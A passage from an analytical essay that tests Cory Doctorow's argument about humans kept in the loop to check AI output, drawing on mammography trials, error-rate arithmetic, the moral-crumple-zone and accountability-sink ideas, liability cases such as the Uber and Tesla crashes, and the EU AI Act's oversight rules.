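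It is uncertain whether these doctors lost any skill. Poland suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, which let the clinics take more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the fall in detection rates. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The two clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, as one would expect if their earlier rates had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed. Replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, three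 of the study's authors said they had designed it to generate hypotheses rather than to settle the question.

### Finding more cancers with less reading

Doctorow's step 3 depends on good checking being expensive, and in his radiology example, checking is either expensive and accurate or cheap and rushed. The Swedish MASAI trial found an alternative to both. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or AI-supported screening.

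In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues used software to give each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists saw only after first looking at the mammogram without the marks. Among the first 80,000 women, this took 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the 83,231 under the standard system.

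In the full trial, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per thousand women and standard screening found 5.0, according to Sánchez. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, which cover interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due or within two years. If tired or trusting radiologists had been missing cancers, many should have appeared as interval cancers. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the result ruled out a 20% increase, the limit the trial had set. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

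Automation blindness should have been worst among the mammograms scoring 1 to 9. Earlier studies of the same software had found 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers in the top tenth. If that held in the trial, the other nine tenths contained fewer than one such cancer per thousand mammograms. A single radiologist read each of these, knowing that the software had rated it lower. Those radiologists may well have missed a large share of the few cancers there. The arrangement worked anyway because the software assigned most of the mammograms with cancer to two readers.

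The trial is strong evidence that radiology can become more accurate without taking more of radiologists' time. It doesn't support dismissing nine radiologists in ten, because a radiologist still read every mammogram, and a department that needed ten people for the reading would still need five or six. The trial also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

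Much of the saving came from dropping a second reader. In the United States, only one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the software is an added expense. ISPOR's *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*, a modelling study of American women, concluded that AI assistance may improve accuracy but is not cost-effective. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, includes a Korean study in which single readers found 5.70 cancers per thousand women with AI and 5.01 without. Doctorow says he would welcome this kind of radiology, which is more accurate and more expensive.

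### Programmers with a doubled quota

Programmers with raised quotas, like those in Doctorow's May 2025 post, have little time to review what an AI writes. Their employer might still point out that it rarely has to revert, or undo, their changes. Suppose a firm orders its developers to double their output with AI. They make twice as many changes to its software, and the share that the firm later reverts does not rise.

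If rushed reviewers were letting through many more serious faults, some of these would break the product and raise the share of changes that developers revert. If that share didn't rise, it would be some evidence against Doctorow. But developers revert a change only when somebody notices a fault and they decide to undo the change instead of patching it. Reversions therefore leave out bugs that developers fixed with a further change, security holes that nobody has found yet, and code that works but will be hard to maintain. These include the subtle errors that Doctorow says reviewers miss. Also, if the number of changes doubled and the share stayed the same, the number of reversions would double too.

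### When the errors get rarer

The most serious objection to Doctorow grants him everything about reviewers. Suppose one AI system makes errors on 5% of items and a better one on 0.1%. Because the better system is so rarely wrong, the people checking it have more or less stopped looking. With invented numbers for 100,000 items:

| | Errors made | Share caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
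| Weaker system | 5,000 | 70% | 1,500 |
| Better system | 100 | 10% | 90 |

A failed human check doesn't prove that the output is bad. The weaker system's reviewer does a decent job, while the better system's reviewer is nearly useless, catching one error for every 10,000 items read. But after review, only 0.09% of the better system's output is wrong, compared with 1.5% of the weaker system's.

The reviewer may even do harm. In another trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with or without access to the language model GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the physicians failed to benefit from so much good advice. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. If the better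 system's reviewer also wrongly "corrected" one right answer in every 2,000, that would add about 50 errors, for a total of 140, compared with 100 if there were no reviewer.

Doctorow replies that the severity of the errors is what matters. The AI in his speech is "usually right, except when it's catastrophically wrong". On the figures above, the better system does more damage overall if the average error that gets through is more than about 17 times as harmful as the weaker system's. That could happen if improvement removes mostly trivial mistakes, but Doctorow gives no reason to expect it, and a better AI might equally make fewer disastrous errors. His argument about scale is stronger. If cheap output leads people to use the better system for 17 times as many decisions, about as many errors get through as before. A model can also repeat the same mistake wherever people use it, as happened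 with the invented library name.

The objection's strength depends on how good AI becomes. Miessler complains that Doctorow treats AI as "auto-complete" and expects employers to reverse their job cuts when the bubble bursts. Miessler sees the reverse centaur as a stage on the way to machines that need no human at all. In his book, Doctorow dismisses the idea that more computing power will turn a word-guessing program into a superintelligence, but the objection requires only that AI make fewer errors than before, as coding models that test their own work already do. If Miessler is right about where AI is heading, Doctorow's case that the products will be "substandard" gets weaker.

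Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, points out that people "were wildly imperfect before AI as well", and that everyone coped. The two radiologists in standard Swedish screening missed about a quarter of the cancers. An AI system may still improve on that even if its reviewer misses some errors. But Downes also asks whether reviewers who do spot an error will be willing or able to overrule the machine.

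All of this depends on somebody knowing the error rate. Hundreds of American hospitals installed a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When independent researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and so can't judge how a system performs overall. To find out whether an AI errs on 5% of items or 0.1%, a hospital has to have people independently check a sample of the AI's output, with enough time to do it properly.

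## Who is blamed when the check fails

An organisation that never measures its AI's error rate may first learn of an error when it hurts somebody, and then someone has to answer for it. Doctorow's final claim is that the reviewer will take the blame and is there for that purpose. He borrows from three writers to make this point, and they don't all mean the same thing.

### Blaming the nearest operator

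In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen "accidentally or intentionally". Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that the operator protects the technology rather than a person.

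Elish built the idea on two accidents. In 1979, a relief valve jammed open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct gauge of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes. But the designers had left out the gauge, and the managers had kept the plant running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe that set off the accident.

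In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. Two of them had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One pilot pulled the nose up, the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators listed several causes, including poor training and confusing feedback from the aircraft, while American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. Elish adds that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

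The two accidents support Doctorow's claim about blame but not his claim about attention. Alarms were sounding in the control room and the cockpit, and the people there knew something was wrong but misunderstood it, so neither accident was a case of automation blindness.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that delivered massive overdoses in the mid-1980s while its display showed the technician that it had delivered nothing. Lawsuits against the manufacturer followed, and the New York Times blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline. Elish offers two reasons why the technicians escaped blame. The publicity came nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also could not have known about the malfunction except from patients' reports of pain.

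Doctorow's radiologist falls somewhere in between. A missed tumour, like the overdoses, usually comes to light slowly and without headlines. But the radiologist had the X-ray, so an expert witness who knows where the tumour was can point to it and ask how anyone overlooked it. The witness did not have to find it among a thousand other images that day.

### A person or a procedure

The economist Dan Davies coined the term "accountability sink" for a different problem. In *The Unaccountability Machine*, it means a system in which an organisation delegates decisions to a rule book or standard procedures, so that nobody can trace a mistake to its source. A passenger bumped from an overbooked flight can shout at the gate attendant, but the attendant didn't make the rule and can't change it, and the complaint never reaches whoever made it. Davies describes this as a break in communication between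 "the decision-maker and the decided-upon" (quoted in Nehrlich, 2024, *The Unaccountability Machine, by Dan Davies*).

Doctorow uses "moral crumple zone" and "accountability sink" almost interchangeably. In the headline of his October 2024 post on Pluralistic, he applies both to the human in the loop, and in his 2025 speech he calls the radiologist who signs the AI's diagnoses an accountability sink. But in Davies's sense of that term, responsibility disappears into a procedure. Elish's "moral crumple zone" fits the radiologist better because responsibility lands on a person, and the patient knows from the signature exactly whom to blame.

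Doctorow's usage has some merit, because a complaint against the radiologist may never reach the executive who set the pace. Davies also gives a good argument that blaming the radiologist would be unfair. His "fundamental law of accountability", quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a reader's note on the book, holds that people can be accountable for a decision exactly as far as they can change it. A radiologist with 29 seconds for each X-ray has time to change very few diagnoses, despite having the formal power to change them all.

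The two problems need different remedies. Requiring a named person to sign for each decision helps when a procedure has left no one responsible, but it makes things worse when a named person is already taking the blame for a system that others control.

### Green's "perverse effect"

Doctorow's third source, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021; published in Computer Law & Security Review in 2022), examines 41 policies that put human reviewers in the loop. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials must be free to depart from the algorithm's advice, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Doctorow explains on Pluralistic that human oversight appeals to governments because an algorithm seems to treat everyone alike while a reviewer seems to take account of individual circumstances, and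 governments want both.

Green argues that people can't do what human oversight policies require. They defer to the algorithm, and explanations of its reasoning can make them defer more. When they do override it, they often bring back the bias it was supposed to remove. He concludes that requiring oversight has a harmful "perverse effect", because the promise of a reviewer reassures the public about algorithms that officials would otherwise have to defend. If the algorithm then fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line staff. In Green's example, Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a mistaken facial-recognition match, and the department disciplined officers.

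The effect of this reassurance is hard to measure, because it depends on whether agencies would have given up their algorithms if they couldn't promise oversight. Some would have kept them anyway. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and seize their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that an audit found 93% of its accusations wrong, compared with 44% in cases a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still appalling, but the reviewers seem to have reduced errors even though they did the job badly. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

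Green's count also suggests a motive that Doctorow overlooks. If the law restricts only "solely" automated decisions, an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a reviewer, however little that reviewer does. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government. An employer who installs a useless reviewer may therefore just be complying with the rules as cheaply as possible, without considering who will take the blame.

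### Four cases

In 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer ran a summer supplement with a reading list of mostly nonexistent books. Marco Buscaglia, the freelancer who compiled the list with a chatbot, said the mistake was entirely his. King Features, the Hearst company that supplied the supplement, stopped working with him.

Doctorow thinks Buscaglia was being paid to take the blame. He relies on the journalist Jason Koebler, who noticed that Buscaglia had written nearly all of the 64-page supplement. When Koebler compiled such lists as an intern, he was one of three, and they had an experienced journalist supervising them and a fact-checking department. Doctorow reasons that nobody could do that much work alone without AI, which is plausible. But he admits he doesn't know whether anyone told Buscaglia to use it, and King Features said it had a strict policy against AI-generated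 content. A company with that policy hadn't openly hired him to supervise an AI, though it may not have cared how one man filled 64 pages. Kyle Kingsbury, whom Willison (2026) quotes, makes the more cautious claim that companies may find it convenient to have subcontractors like Buscaglia to blame. In this case, readers mocked the newspapers too.

The case that best fits Doctorow's argument is the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber killed Elaine Herzberg. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed. Within days, Elish recounts, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that Vasquez might face charges.

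The National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It said an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. But it criticised Uber too, for assessing risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had recently cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Its software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was off in self-driving mode.

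Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, but the following year they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family. Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, because she could have put the phone away and braked. Still, research on long, dull monitoring would have led any employer to expect some drivers to stop watching, and Uber was in the best position to prevent it.

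In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 ruling by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, there was no reviewer to blame. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal disagreed and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

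Hiring a scapegoat usually wouldn't protect a company, because employers are generally liable for negligent mistakes their employees make at work. Air Canada would very likely still have owed the money if a member of staff had approved the chatbot's answer. A hospital is in much the same position if it employs its radiologists. It has better protection if they work for a separate practice with its own malpractice insurance, as many American radiologists do.

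In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla blamed the driver for a fatal crash that happened while its Autopilot driver-assistance system was on. George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida in 2019 when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with the victims before the trial. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the responsibility on him and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has said it will appeal, so the amount could still change.

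The human in the loop doesn't always take all the blame. In these four cases, individuals suffered the criminal conviction, the lost work and much of the shame, but companies also paid. Having a person in the loop did little to protect Tesla financially. It may protect managers better than companies, since no executive was convicted. Famous cases are a poor sample, though, and ordinary ones may go worse for the operator. Crootof and colleagues report that American judges regularly assign liability for accidents involving robots to the human in the loop, rather than to the robot or the people who designed or deployed it.

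None of this establishes that companies put people in the loop in order to blame them. That stronger version of step 5 needs evidence of intent, such as a memo or a contract, and Doctorow doesn't offer any. The weaker version, that the person who signed gets the blame whatever the employer intended, is often partly true.

### What else a reviewer might be for

Doctorow judges reviewers by whether they catch errors. Crootof and colleagues, who are law professors, list nine roles a human in the loop might play, and correcting errors is part of only one. A person might be there to give reasons for a decision, so that a prisoner refused parole can accept or contest it. Some people think letting a machine make such a decision treats the prisoner as an object, and that a human decision-maker shows more respect. A reviewer's slowness can also be useful. Requiring a person to approve each trade,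 for example, would restrain high-speed trading.

These roles need different powers. To correct errors, a reviewer must be able to change the result. To justify a decision, they must understand how the machine reached it, but may not need the power to change it. For taking the blame, "perhaps their mere powerless presence is enough". Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which role they intend, or to make the system's designers state it. The researchers suspect, though, that designers would be reluctant to admit that a reviewer was there to absorb liability.

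They also think it can be legitimate to hold the human responsible if that person has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. Doctorow's radiologist has the first three but lacks the time, and the hospital decides how much time to provide.

The list from Crootof and colleagues gives good reasons to keep human review even though people miss errors. For example, a judge who rarely improves on a sentencing algorithm might still owe the defendant an explanation. But the list is a weaker defence of the kind of review Doctorow describes, because someone who approves a decision in a few seconds can't explain it honestly or give the person affected a hearing. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer may only rubber-stamp decisions. Their list also matters less for X-rays, where the patient mainly wants someone to find the tumour.

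### Rules for the people doing the checking

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI, such as systems for screening job applicants, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

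Article 14 doesn't yet apply to these systems. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to delay it until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

Knowing about automation bias is weak protection, since the Pakistani physicians followed ChatGPT's bad advice despite their training. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Michael Hallsworth, who writes about behavioural science, says the Act doesn't address whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the job, or how long they can keep it up. He is wrong about skills, because Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. But he is right that the Act doesn't limit how long anyone may spend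 monitoring or how many decisions they may review in an hour, so an employer could train its overseers well and still give them far too much to read.

Some American safety rules treat an operator's mistake as something designers should plan for. Crootof and colleagues describe rules for automatic train control that require designers to keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, give adequate warning before the operator has to act, and make errors easy to recover from. After Three Mile Island, regulators required new nuclear plants to have control rooms designed around what is known about human performance. Such rules are expensive, and Crootof and colleagues accept that the expense may be harder to justify where nobody's life is at risk.

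Green would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the algorithm. An agency would first have to justify using it and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review that case through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Walter (2023) similarly recommended that the draft AI Act use human overseers only where someone has proved that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The Swedish mammography trial is evidence of this kind. Few agencies could run a trial that large, but many could test their reviewers with planted errors at a realistic pace.

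Doctorow's remedy is to give workers control over how they use the tools. In the speech on Pluralistic, he calls for sectoral bargaining, in which all the workers in an industry negotiate a contract with all its employers. He credits it for the success of the Hollywood writers' strike and says American law has denied it to most other workers since the late 1940s. Green's proposal covers only governments, so it wouldn't have applied to the company that published the reading list. A union contract could, and it could also limit how many X-rays a radiologist reads in a day, which matters more than any warning about automation bias. Control may also help workers pay attention. Hallsworth writes that people who feel able to influence the outcome are more motivated, even when the work is dull, and less likely to feel that the result isn't their responsibility.

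But workers can control the pace and still not know how many errors they are missing. Their interests can also differ from the public's. One of the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues describe is the "warm body", a person kept in the loop to preserve a job. They warn that professionals often defend such jobs by claiming to catch errors, and that protecting doctors' jobs is no benefit if the doctors then injure more patients. Doctorow says that workers and the people they serve are on the same side. That is usually true when the issue is pace, but it may not be if the AI does better alone than with a reviewer, as GPT-4 did on the written cases. Green's test could reveal that, but a union whose members would lose their jobs has little reason to ask for it.
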